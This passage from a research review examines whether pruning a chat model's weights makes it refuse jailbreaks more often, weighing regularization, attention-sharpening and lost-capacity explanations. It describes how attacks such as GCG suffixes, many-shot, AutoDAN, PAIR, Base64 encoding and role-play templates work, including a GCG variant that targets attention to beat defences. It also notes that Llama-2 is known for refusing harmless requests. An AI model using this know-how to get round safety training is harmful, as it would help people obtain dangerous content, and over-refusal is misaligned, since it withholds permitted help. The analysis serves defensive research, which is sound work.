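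Pruning lowered the average squared error in eleven of the twelve settings, nine of them with a p-value below 0.05, but the changes were tiny. With 20 features and little noise, the error fell from 1.48 to 1.45, and with more noise it rose from 2.50 to 2.56. With 200 features, every reduction was under 0.1%.

The paper presents the simulation result as better generalization across domain shifts, but it is ordinary generalization, because the test data come from the same process as the training data, with the same true weights. The simulation also doesn't test what distinguishes Wanda from magnitude pruning. All the features have nearly the same overall size, so both methods rank the weights almost exactly the same way.

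The reported errors also don't fit the simulation as described. With $n$ training points, $d$ normally distributed features and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the expected test error of least squares is

$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{d}{n-d-1}\right)$$

For the first setting, with $\sigma = 0.2$ and $d = 20$, this gives 0.041, not 1.48. With 200 features it gives 0.05, but the table lists 262 for one such setting and 116 for the other. About 98% of the 0.041 is noise that no choice of weights can remove, so pruning would have had almost nothing to improve. Either the simulation differed from its description or the table measures something else. Until someone resolves this, the regression lends the hypothesis little support.

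### What would count against the hypothesis

Hasan and colleagues use regularization in a way that can explain almost any result. It can explain the rise in refusals at 20% sparsity as a benefit of regularization and the fall at 30% as the effect of too much. It can also explain why Mistral didn't change, because the model lacked safety training to build on, and why the peak came later under GCG, because a stronger attack needs more regularization. To be testable, the hypothesis needs a measure of regularization that doesn't depend on the refusals it is meant to explain.

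The gap that Chen and colleagues used could help test whether pruning regularizes a chat model. A researcher could fine-tune the model to refuse a known set of harmful requests, then compare how often it refuses those requests and new ones. If pruning acts as a regularizer, it should narrow the gap by making the model refuse more of the new requests. If the gap narrowed only because the model refused fewer of the old requests, pruning would just have undone some of the fine-tuning.

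The wrong-label experiment also has a direct counterpart, in which a known share of the harmful requests in the training set are paired with compliant answers. If pruning acts as a regularizer, the pruned model should lose those answers sooner than its refusals. Losing both at the same rate would point to general damage.

If overfitting is the problem, other regularizers, such as fewer epochs of safety fine-tuning or a stronger penalty on large weights, should also increase refusals of jailbreaks. They should not increase refusals of harmless requests in the same templates.

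The regularization explanation fits poorly with the different effects of random pruning on image classifiers and on Llama-2 Chat. When Jin and colleagues deleted weights at random instead of by size, the image classifiers coped better with wrong labels in 9 of 13 tests, as one would expect if the benefit came from having fewer weights. Random deletion made Llama-2 Chat less safe. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the image classifiers were retrained after each deletion and Llama-2 Chat was not. But pruning regularized the image classifiers by making them fit their data again with fewer weights, which can't happen without retraining.

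## Does pruning work by sharpening attention?

Hasan and colleagues also suggest that pruning sharpens attention, so the model attends more to the harmful request and less to the jailbreak template around it. This idea is more specific than the regularization hypothesis and easier to test, because researchers can measure attention directly and sharpen it without pruning.

### Temperature and entropy

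An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. In each head, a token gives a score $s_i$ to itself and to every earlier token, based on how well its query vector matches their key vectors. The softmax function turns these scores into attention weights that add up to 1:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ is 1 in an ordinary model. Lowering it widens the gaps between scores, which sharpens attention. Attention entropy measures how evenly the weights are spread:

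$$H = -\sum_i \alpha_i \ln \alpha_i$$

Attention entropy is zero if one token gets all the attention and $\ln n$ if $n$ tokens share it equally. The table shows three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 at two temperatures.

| Token | Score | Weight at $T = 1$ | Weight at $T = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 67% | 87% |
| B | 1 | 24% | 12% |
| C | 0 | 9% | 2% |
| Entropy (maximum 1.10) | | 0.83 | 0.44 |

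Lowering the temperature increases the share of attention on whichever token already has the most. If A belongs to the harmful request and the other two tokens to the template, sharpening raises the request's share from 67% to 87%. But if only B belongs to the request, the request's share falls from 24% to 12%. Lower entropy therefore doesn't by itself mean more attention to the request. Average entropy can also fall because more attention goes to an irrelevant token, such as the marker at the start of the text, which often gets a large share in language models.

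It isn't obvious why pruning would sharpen attention. Deleting weights from the matrices that produce queries and keys tends to shrink the attention scores, and shrinking every score by the same factor flattens attention, just as raising the softmax temperature does. If pruning lowers attention entropy, it must change some scores more than others.

### Two measurements on Llama-2 Chat

Hasan and colleagues calculated the entropy of Llama-2 Chat's attention and averaged it over their harmful prompts and all layers and heads. Pruning lowered the average, but the reduction levelled off at 20% sparsity.

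Their second measurement, which they call IgnoreJailbreak, is the share of attention that tokens of the harmful request give to one another:

$$\frac{\sum_{x}\sum_{l,h}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}_x}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{T}_x,\, j \le i} \alpha_{ij}^{(l,h)}}{\sum_{x}\sum_{l,h}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}_x}\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}^{(l,h)}}$$

Here $\mathcal{T}_x$ is the set of request tokens in prompt $x$, and $\alpha_{ij}^{(l,h)}$ is the attention from token $i$ to token $j$ in head $h$ of layer $l$. If 30% of the request tokens' attention goes to the request and 70% to everything else, the ratio is 0.3. Pruning raised this ratio, which peaked at 20% sparsity.

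Refusals of the jailbreak templates also peaked at 20% sparsity, so the ratio fits them better than entropy does. Between 20% and 30%, entropy stayed about the same while average refusals fell by 11 points, so sharpness alone can't explain the fall. Neither measurement fits the GCG results, which were best at 30%, but those results are too few to be strong evidence.

The matching peaks are also weak evidence. The refusal tests covered only three pruned versions of the model, so two unrelated measures would peak at the same sparsity about a third of the time. Both attention measurements come only from Llama-2 Chat. Mistral would have been a useful comparison because pruning hardly changed its refusals. If pruning still sharpened its attention, sharpening would not be enough to cause refusals.

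Hasan and colleagues could test the ratio further with data they already have. If attention to the request drives refusals, the ratio at 30% sparsity should fall for the three templates whose refusals dropped sharply (CODE, GAME and TOMNJERRY) and not for the rest.

The ratio also leaves out attention from the last tokens of the prompt, which probably matters most because the model starts its answer from them. It covers only what request tokens attend to. Those tokens can't attend to a GCG suffix, because it comes after them, so the ratio is the same whether or not the suffix works.

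### Attention slips away from the request

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured attention from the last token of the prompt instead. For each head, they added up the attention this token gives to the harmful request, $p$, and compared it with and without the jailbreak text:

$$\text{attention rate} = \frac{p_{\text{with jailbreak text}}}{p_{\text{request alone}}}$$

GCG ran for 2,000 steps on 100 AdvBench requests, with 60-token suffixes. In Gemma2-9B, the median attention rate across layers and heads fell from about 0.8 to 0.3 during the run. The rate started below 1 because any added text takes some attention from the request. Optimizing the suffix caused the further drop. Attention to the request also fell in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B.

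AutoDAN and many-shot jailbreaking (which fills the prompt with invented dialogues of an assistant answering harmful questions) do not start from a neutral suffix in the same way. For these attacks, Hu and colleagues took finished jailbreaks and replaced between 12.5% and 100% of the added text with the letter x. The more of the original text they left in place, the more often the attack succeeded and the less attention the request received. However, meaningful text may draw more attention than a string of x's whether or not it is a jailbreak, so harmless text of the same length would have been a better comparison.

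*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) provides stronger evidence that attention causes the jailbreak, at least for GCG. Chat software adds a few formatting tokens between the user's message and the model's answer. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful GCG jailbreaks of Gemma2-2B and blocked these tokens from attending to the suffix. Nearly all the jailbreaks then failed. They also copied the attention output at these tokens from successful jailbreaks into failed ones with the same request, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

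They also measured how much the suffix contributed to the attention output at the last formatting token. GCG suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much as other suffixes, including a handwritten jailbreak that told the model to cooperate. The mechanism therefore seems strongest for GCG, but the best evidence that pruning increases refusals comes from handwritten templates.

### Sharpening attention without pruning

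Hu and colleagues then turned their finding into a defence. When the model generates an answer token, they recalculate its attention to the $n$ prompt tokens at a temperature below 1:

$$\alpha'_i = \Big(\sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_j\Big) \cdot \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s_j/T}}$$

The first factor keeps total attention to the prompt unchanged, so the method only moves attention between prompt tokens. It doesn't change the weights and adds almost no computation.

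They tested it on jailbreaks from GCG, AutoDAN, many-shot jailbreaking and PAIR, and judged the answers with HarmBench's classifier. They measured answer quality with AlpacaEval, in which a model answers 805 ordinary instructions and GPT-4 compares its answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins.

| Model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, sharpened | Win rate, undefended | Win rate, sharpened |
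|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 100% | 75% | 79.5 | 78.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 53% | 79.1 | 76.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 47% | 86.8 | 84.4 |
| Gemma2 9B | 100% | 28% | 87.1 | 84.4 |
| Average | 100% | 51% | 83.2 | 80.7 |

Sharpening halved attack success and lowered the win rate by an average of 2.4 points. Token Highlighter, a defence that weakens the prompt tokens most responsible for an agreeable reply, did about as well (48% attack success and a win rate of 82.9). SmoothLLM, which combines the model's responses to 20 randomly altered copies of the prompt, lowered attack success to 29% but cut the win rate to 66.1. Hu and colleagues chose a separate temperature for each model to balance safety against quality, which probably makes their method look a little better than it is. Like the capability benchmarks of Hasan and colleagues, AlpacaEval reveals little about over-refusal.

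The attack success rate on the undefended models is 100% because Hu and colleagues kept only prompts that had already worked on them. Any change to the model can therefore only lower the rate. Some attacks may also fail only because they were tuned to the original model, as in Wei's test with precomputed suffixes.

An appendix reports a better test, which reran GCG on the sharpened models. Average attack success was 42% at the normal temperature, 34% at $T = 0.4$ and 23% at $T = 0.2$. Sharpening still helps, but less, and temperatures as low as 0.2 also reduce answer quality more. The benefit also varies between models. Qwen's rate fell from 63% to 11% at $T = 0.2$, which accounts for about two thirds of the average improvement, while Llama's fell only from 11% to 9%.

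### Refusing the request or missing it

Hu and colleagues consider two ways sharpening could defeat an attack. Attention may concentrate on the harmful request, so the model detects it and refuses. Or it may concentrate on the jailbreak text, leaving too little on the request for the model to give a relevant harmful answer. The three-token example shows that a lower temperature can have either effect, depending on which tokens already score highest.

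Hasan's judge counted an irrelevant answer as a successful jailbreak, so only more frequent refusals would support their explanation. HarmBench's classifier checks for harmful content, so it counts an irrelevant answer as a successful defence. Sharpening could therefore have lowered attack success in Hu's tests without increasing refusals. Counting refusals and irrelevant answers separately would show which effect was at work.

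*DETAM* (2025) gives some support to the idea that attention to the request helps a model refuse. Its defence changes attention only in heads that respond strongly to jailbreaks. When the defence succeeded, the model attended much more to the user's actual request, relative to the jailbreak text, than when it failed. Changing the same number of randomly chosen heads gave different results, so the choice of heads matters. Averaging over all heads, as Hasan and colleagues did, could miss such changes.

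### Sharp attention can hide gradients

Sharpening could also produce gradient masking, since GCG relies on gradients to pick candidate tokens. The sensitivity of a token's attention weight to its own score is

$$\frac{\partial \alpha_i}{\partial s_i} = \frac{\alpha_i(1-\alpha_i)}{T}$$

For token A in the example, this is 0.22 at $T = 1$, 0.19 at $T = 0.4$ and 0.03 at $T = 0.2$. Mild sharpening barely changes the gradient, but strong sharpening almost removes it because one token already has nearly all the attention. GCG could fail at $T = 0.2$ because the gradient gives its search little guidance, even if working suffixes still exist.

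Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) found this problem in vision transformers in *Give Me Your Attention*. An attacker can change what a token contributes or how much attention it gets. In most cases, the gradient through the attention weights was about 20 times smaller than the one through the contributions, so standard attacks mostly changed the contributions. They instead optimized the attention scores directly, before the softmax, to draw attention to a small patch of the image. Patches covering 0.5% of the image reduced one transformer's accuracy to as low as 0%.

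Ben-Tov and colleagues built a similar attack on language models by adding a term to GCG's objective that rewards attention from the formatting tokens to the suffix. They optimized each suffix for one request and tested it on hundreds of others. The added term raised the average success rate from 11% to 21% on Gemma2-2B, from 2% to 9% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 35% to 39% on a small Qwen model. Hu and colleagues used standard GCG in their adaptive test, so they didn't test sharpening against an attack that targets attention. Running PAIR again on the sharpened models would be a simpler check, since PAIR needs no gradients.

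### When flatter attention is safer

Several studies found that the opposite intervention also helps. Ben-Tov and colleagues shrank the top 1% of attention contributions to the formatting tokens, ranked by weight, to a tenth of their size. GCG prompts that had worked 60% of the time then worked only 9% of the time on Gemma2, 16% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1, while AlpacaEval scores fell by at most about two points. Like Hu's main test, this one used ready-made prompts. Testing Hu's prompts at temperatures above 1 would show whether sharpening itself protects the model or any disturbance does.

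*Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (Gu, Tresp and Qin, 2021) also found that flatter attention made a vision model more robust. Gu and colleagues divided each image into 196 patches and altered some of them. When the alterations were random corruptions such as noise, a transformer gave those patches less attention and made fewer errors than a convolutional network of similar size. But an attacker who optimized a single patch could draw the transformer's attention to it and fool the model 61.5% of the time, versus 30.6% for the convolutional network. They therefore used temperature to smooth the attention weights so that one patch could not dominate, and report that this improved robustness.

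The experiment that comes closest to testing Hasan's hypothesis also found that sharper attention made attacks easier. In *Understanding and Mitigating Token-Pruning-Induced Vulnerabilities in VLMs*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) pruned image tokens in LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. This removes parts of the input but leaves the weights unchanged. Six methods that keep the tokens that look most important all sharpened attention (lowered its entropy) and raised attack success from 54% to between 60% and 63%. Deleting the same share of tokens at random had little effect on either.

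Wang and colleagues then varied the temperature of attention to the image in a model pruned with one of these methods, TRIM. As they lowered the temperature from 1.9 to 1.0, entropy fell from 2.8 to 2.3 and attack success rose from 58% to 65%. This is direct evidence that sharpness affected safety, since the same tokens were present throughout. The relationship is less consistent across the six pruning methods. FasterVLM had the second-highest entropy but the highest attack success.

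In these attacks, the image contains much of the harmful content, typically in the foreground. Removing the foreground lowered attack success from 59% to 50%, while removing the background raised it to 66%. So more attention to the harmful content made this model comply more often. A model has to process a request whether it refuses or complies, and attention alone doesn't determine which it will do. Sharper attention may lead to refusal only if the model's safety training is strong enough. That would fit Hasan's contrast between Llama-2 Chat and Mistral, but nobody has tested it.

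Entropy alone is also a poor warning sign. Dang, Zhang and colleagues point out in *TERM*, a defence from November 2026, that harmless prompts can produce broad attention and short or encoded attacks can produce concentrated attention. They compare entropy during the answer with the same prompt's entropy before the answer began. When attention becomes more diffuse than this baseline, the defence weakens or reverses the update that one layer makes to the model's internal state.

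On Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the average share of attacks blocked from 38% to 97%, and refusals of harmless prompts fell from 5.6% to 1.4%. Without the prompt's own baseline, the defence still blocked 94% of attacks but refused 78% of harmless prompts. Without the ability to reverse the layer's update, it blocked only 42% of attacks. Because the method doesn't sharpen attention, its success isn't evidence that sharper attention protects a model. Dang and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work.

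### Separating sharpness from pruning

The most direct test would be to raise the attention temperature of Llama-2 Chat at 20% attention sparsity until entropy returned to its original level, then repeat the refusal test. Refusals should fall back to the dense model's level if sharper attention explains the gain, and stay as high as before if something else does. A second test would be to sharpen the dense model's attention until its entropy matched the pruned model's, which should raise refusals by the same amount if the hypothesis is right.

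Each head would need its own temperature, because matching only the average could leave some heads too sharp and others too flat. The test should also include harmless tasks in the same templates as a control, which the original study lacked. No one appears to have run this experiment on a chat model with pruned weights.

Matching the entropy exactly would not fully undo pruning's effect on attention. Pruning can change which token has the highest score, and adjusting the temperature cannot reverse this because it keeps the tokens in the same order. A head could therefore return to its original entropy and still focus on a different part of the prompt. To remove this difference too, the researcher could replace the pruned model's attention weights with those recorded from the dense model on the same prompt.

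A simpler test is to prune different attention matrices separately. Hasan and colleagues pruned all four weight matrices in each attention layer. Two of these produce the queries and keys, which determine where attention goes, and the other two determine what information it carries. If pruning works by redirecting attention, pruning only the query and key matrices should produce most of the gain in refusals, and pruning only the other two should produce little, since it can affect attention only indirectly, by changing the inputs to later layers.

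## Does reduced capacity help or hurt?

Pruning leaves a network with fewer weights, which limits how complex a function it can represent. Image classifiers need more capacity to be robust than to be accurate, so losing capacity should make them less robust. In language models, some jailbreaks work only if the model is capable enough to follow them. A pruned model might then resist an attack because it can't carry out the request, rather than because it has become better at refusing.

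### Robust classifiers need larger networks

A robust classifier has to put every permitted perturbation of a training image on the correct side of a boundary, while an ordinary classifier only has to do this for the image itself. A straight line that separates two groups of points may still cut through the squares of permitted perturbations around them, in which case the robust boundary has to bend. Mądry and colleagues gave this as the reason robustness takes more capacity.

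Madry et al. tested how capacity affects robustness on handwritten digits, starting with a very small network (2 filters in the first layer, 4 in the second, then 64 units) and repeatedly doubling its size. The smallest networks classified digits accurately after ordinary training, but when trained on images attacked with PGD, they predicted the same digit for every image. Ye et al. later saw the same collapse, but found that a pruned network of the same shape was robust. A small network can therefore fail under adversarial training even when a robust network of its size exists.

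Extra capacity helps much less without adversarial training. Mądry's group found that larger networks trained only on clean images were more robust to one-step attacks. However, *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports that widening a network brought no real robustness once the tests included the Carlini–Wagner attack. This fits what Wang's group found in 2018: pruned networks lost accuracy under FGSM, while PGD broke both dense and pruned networks.

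### The universal law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting data smoothly takes many more weights than merely fitting it. Suppose a network with $p$ weights fits $n$ training examples, each described by $d$ numbers. With high probability, its Lipschitz constant satisfies, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

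Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise level, the average squared error that even the best possible predictor makes because the input does not fully determine the label, and $\varepsilon$ is how far the network's training error falls below it. A network that fits the data this closely with a Lipschitz constant of about 1 needs roughly $nd$ weights, whereas about $n$ are enough if the network does not have to be smooth.

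The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions that makes a slowly changing function give almost the same output for nearly all inputs. Suppose each training example has a random label of +1 or −1. A function with Lipschitz constant $L$ can't output both values often, so its chance of fitting all $n$ labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A network with $p$ weights can represent roughly $e^p$ meaningfully different functions. One of them is likely to fit only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, and rearranging gives the law.

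MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, so $nd$ is about 47 million. Ignoring constants, a network with 470,000 weights must have a Lipschitz constant of at least 10. A version of the theorem for sparse networks counts only the nonzero weights, again up to a logarithmic factor. Pruning 90% of this network's weights would raise the minimum from 10 to about 32.

Real digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. If their effective dimension is between 15 and 150, the law requires about 1 to 10 million weights. In experiments by Mądry's group, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 weights and reached 95% at about 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison highly speculative. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion weights, about a hundred times more than robust networks had at the time.

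The law sets a minimum for the Lipschitz constant, so a large network may be smooth but need not be. It applies only to networks that fit their training labels more closely than the noise level, and a developer can avoid it by stopping training earlier. The results of heavy adversarial pruning are therefore consistent with the law. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so at 99% sparsity it keeps about two for every CIFAR-10 training image. HARP's ResNet-18 still had 45.5% robust accuracy at that sparsity, but this is far from the close, smooth fit the law describes.

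Later work has relaxed the law's assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the condition on the data distribution. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that that paper's results include a lower bound of order $n^{1/d}$ that adding weights cannot reduce, and that other researchers have extended the law to common classification losses. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers networks with several outputs and training examples that depend on one another.

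### What more scale buys

Between 2017 and 2023, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 rose from 44% to 71%, according to *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023). The paper also found that extra computation improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, separated the effects of model size and data. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images and fitted the loss under attack with

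$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the number of images and $E$ the loss that no amount of scale removes. The other letters are constants estimated from the data. Fewer weights raise the first term, but more images can make up for it by lowering the second.

Using this formula, they trained a network with 79 million weights that reached 71.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. It beat the previous best network, which had 267 million weights, by about one point with the same training computation. They also estimated that a network half the ideal size needs only about 10% more computation if the developer trains it on enough extra data. This may help explain why adversarial pruning methods, which add many epochs of training, lose so little robustness at moderate sparsity.

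Their largest network reached 73.7% accuracy, but the formula predicts that accuracy levels off near 90%, partly because some attacked images no longer clearly show the labelled object. Three members of the team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked images that fooled this network, and the team judged 727 of them invalid for this reason.

Robust accuracy still varies widely in more recent comparisons. The robust models in *VanillaBench* (2026) keep between 27% and 64% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and between 26% and 64% on ImageNet with half the perturbation budget. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared 36 vision models and found that a tenfold increase in model size lowered attack success by 13.4% on average, compared with 3.2% for a tenfold increase in data. Its attacks were random perturbations, masks, corruptions and similar changes,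 so this result is weak evidence about gradient-based attacks.

### Jailbreaks that need a capable model

The opposite argument applies to some jailbreaks. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives, where a prompt sets the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse. The second is mismatched generalization, where a prompt uses an ability the model gained from its broad initial training but its safety training never covered.

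"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" uses Base64, a standard way of writing data as strings of letters and digits, as its main example of mismatched generalization. A model that learned to read Base64 from web text may follow an encoded request without recognizing that it should refuse. The attack doesn't work on a model that can't read Base64.

They used 32 harmful requests to test both kinds of attack on GPT-4 and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, and labelled the answers by hand. They marked an answer "unclear" if the model misunderstood the prompt or went off topic. The table gives percentages for two role-play templates and for Base64.

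| Attack | GPT-4: complied | Refused | Unclear | GPT-3.5: complied | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 75 | 19 | 6 | 97 | 3 | 0 |
| Developer mode | 53 | 44 | 3 | 78 | 22 | 0 |
| Base64 | 34 | 66 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 91 |

GPT-3.5 resisted Base64 almost entirely because it failed to understand it. It refused only 6% of the encoded requests, while GPT-4 refused 66%. But the role-play templates worked better on GPT-3.5, the weaker model. One of the ten templates in Hasan's study, also called AIM, accounted for a third of the total gain at 20% sparsity. If pruning had simply made Llama-2 Chat a weaker model, this comparison suggests that AIM should have worked more often after pruning, but it worked less often.

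*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much ability different jailbreaks require of a model. The researchers put harmless biology questions into 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which encode the text, and compared accuracy with and without the jailbreaks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while the more capable Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% with maximum reasoning. Much of the difference came from encoded text that Haiku 4.5 could not read. With role-play and similar methods, every model more capable than Haiku 4.5 lost less than 10%.

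Hasan's templates are in plain English, so they are in the less demanding group. However, Llama-2 7B is much weaker than any of these Claude models and may have trouble following long templates that a 2026 model follows easily.

### Attack success across models

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) found that weaker models were easier to jailbreak, which is evidence against the idea that incapacity protects models in general. In the study, language models attacked 29 target models in more than 600 pairings, using four methods, including PAIR, that rewrite prompts as a person would. HarmBench's classifier, which scored the answers, counts a useless reply as a failed attack, so the weaker models did worse even though the scoring favoured them.

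Attack success depended on the gap between the two models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. For an attacker with score $a$ and a target with score $t$, the typical curve for the success rate $q$ was

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = 1.73\left(\log\frac{a}{1-a} - \log\frac{t}{1-t}\right) - 0.79$$

The curve gives a rough idea of how much a small loss of ability should matter. At 20% attention sparsity, Llama-2 Chat's score on MMLU, an easier test of the same kind, fell from 48.3% to 47.5%. If the curve applied to MMLU scores, this drop would raise attack success by at most 1.4 points. That change is small, and a rise in attack success would not explain more refusals.

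However, all three sizes of Llama-2 and the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 were much harder to jailbreak than the curve predicts from their ability. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that heavy safety training explains this, and they note that Llama-2 is known for refusing harmless requests. Hasan's largest gain therefore came from a model whose resistance depends unusually little on its general ability.

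A model's size is also different from its ability. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) reports how attack success correlates with several properties of small models. A correlation coefficient of −1 would mean that attack success always falls as the property rises.

| Property of the model | Plain harmful requests | Human-written jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | −0.21 | 0.09 |
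| Amount of training text | −0.49 | −0.52 |
| MMLU score | −0.71 | −0.33 |

The correlations with the number of weights could easily be due to chance. Models trained on more text resisted both kinds of prompt better, but they may also have had newer safety training.

The effect of model size also depends on the kind of attack. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) notes that attacks that fill the prompt with examples often work better on larger models that accept longer prompts. Panfilov and colleagues cite the same paper for preliminary evidence that GCG succeeds less often on larger Qwen2.5 models. *Scaling Trends* also warns against drawing conclusions from a few model sizes and a fixed amount of attack computation, since either the attacker or the defender could gain by using more computation.

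### Did the pruned chat model lose ability?

Hasan and colleagues argue that the gain they found does not come from poorer understanding, because the pruned models did nearly as well as the originals on standard benchmarks. These are the scores for Llama-2 Chat, in percent.

| Benchmark | Dense | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 52.9 | 52.9 | 53.4 | 53.4 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 78.6 | 78.2 | 77.9 | 76.9 |
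| MMLU (general knowledge) | 48.3 | 48.1 | 47.5 | 47.0 |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 45.6 | 45.4 | 45.8 | 45.0 |
| Winogrande (ambiguous pronouns) | 71.7 | 71.4 | 70.7 | 71.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 19.7 | 17.8 | 18.2 | 15.5 |
| AltQA (finding a number in a long text) | 52.2 | 52.6 | 52.0 | 48.7 |

At 20% sparsity, where refusals peaked, the changes are small. The largest, a 1.5-point fall on GSM8K, could be chance, since the benchmark has 1,319 questions. The 4.2-point fall on GSM8K at 30% sparsity probably is not chance, and it means the model solved about a fifth fewer problems than before. AltQA also fell by 3.5 points at 30%.

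Real damage to the model's abilities therefore appears at 30% sparsity, where refusals fell, and not at 20%, where they rose. Hasan's judge counted incomplete answers as successful attacks, so failed attempts to answer would have raised the reported attack success rate. Such failures can't explain the extra refusals at 20%, but they may explain some of the drop in refusals at 30%.

This answers the simplest form of the objection, but incompetence could still raise the refusal rate. For example, the judge was told to count an answer as a refusal if it declines to attempt the task and gives no relevant information, which could include a confused reply such as "I don't understand your request". GPT-3.5 gave this kind of reply to a Base64 prompt, and Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt labelled such answers "unclear".

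The pruned model may instead have understood the harmful request but lost some of its ability to follow the template. A jailbreak template works only if the model follows it. Llama-2 Chat refused 62.5% of requests inside templates but 85.8% of the same requests without one. If pruning made the model ignore the template in about a quarter of the prompts, the refusal rate would rise by roughly the 6.4 points observed. These refusals would be genuine, but they would come from a loss of ability and might disappear with a simpler template.

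Ignoring a quarter of the templates would be a large change for a model whose benchmark scores stayed almost the same. AltQA uses texts of about 2,000 tokens, longer than any of the jailbreak prompts, and the 20%-sparse model did almost as well on it as the original. In the published example with the KEVIN template, the pruned model also kept the character's name and manner while refusing. But most of these benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, and none measures how well a model follows a long list of unusual instructions. IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, would be more informative.

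Hasan and colleagues could also check this with the answers they already have. The KEVIN template includes an instruction to begin every answer with the character's name, so a refusal that begins with the name shows that the model followed at least part of the template. If pruning mainly stopped the model from following templates, the share of refusals that begin with the name should fall at 20% sparsity.

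### Why a pruned model is not a small model

The trend across model sizes can't predict the effect of pruning Llama-2 Chat, because the studies of model size compare models that developers trained separately. A small model learns less from its training text and then gets its own safety training. Llama-2 Chat learned both its abilities and its refusals with all of its nearly 7 billion weights. Pruning its attention layers to 20% sparsity then removed about 430 million of them, chosen because they contributed little to its output.

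Ye's group found that filter-pruned image classifiers were more robust than classifiers of the same architecture that were trained small from the start. Both could represent exactly the same functions, so the advantage must have come from training at full size, which produced good weights that training the small network did not.

Bubeck and Sellke show that this advantage has a limit. They proved that distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one, can relax their law by only a logarithmic factor, and the same theorem applies to pruning. Starting with a large network can make a robust small one easier to find, but it can't give the small one much more capacity than its remaining weights allow.

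At Hasan's light sparsities, that limit hardly matters, because removing those 430 million weights would raise the law's minimum Lipschitz constant by only about 3%, even if the law applied to chat models. It matters more whether pruning damages the model's abilities or its refusals first. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt argue that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Pruning could narrow the gap between the two by removing rarely used abilities that safety training never covered, or widen it by removing refusals while those abilities survive.

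Encoded requests would be a good way to test whether reduced capacity helps or hurts. Researchers could prune a chat model that reads Base64 well, then measure at each sparsity level how accurately it answers harmless encoded questions and how often it refuses harmful ones. If decoding failed first, pruning would block the attack without making the model better at recognizing harmful requests. The pruned model would be easier to exploit than the original if it stopped refusing while it could still decode. Llama-2 7B is probably too weak to decode Base64 reliably even before pruning, so the test needs a more capable model.

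## Which vision results should carry over to jailbreaks?

The vision studies tested attackers who can change an image only slightly and who succeed if the model mislabels it. A jailbreaker can write any prompt but needs a useful answer to a harmful request. There is little reason to expect a result about small changes to hold for jailbreaks unless something connects the two problems. Text classifiers, attacks on a language model's internal vectors, and images given to chat models are three intermediate cases that show where a connection exists.

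### Four differences between the problems

| | Attack on an image classifier | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed change | A small change to each pixel, such as 8/255 | Any sequence of tokens |
| What must stay the same | What the picture shows | What the attacker wants to know |
| Attacker's goal | Any wrong label | A long, useful answer |
| Source of the defended behaviour | Training on the main task | Safety training added after the main task |

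In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) constrain the prompt's meaning instead of setting a perturbation budget. They split each prompt into a concept, such as a tutorial on making a cake, and a query, the wording that asks for it. The attacker must keep the concept but may change the query in any way that still makes sense. This definition covers both role-play templates and suffixes, but it provides no measure of distance, since two queries about the same concept may have no words in common.

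Damage from pruning can help an attack on an image classifier but hinder a jailbreak of a chat model. Any mistake the classifier makes is a success for the attacker, but a jailbreak succeeds only if the chat model can still write a useful answer.

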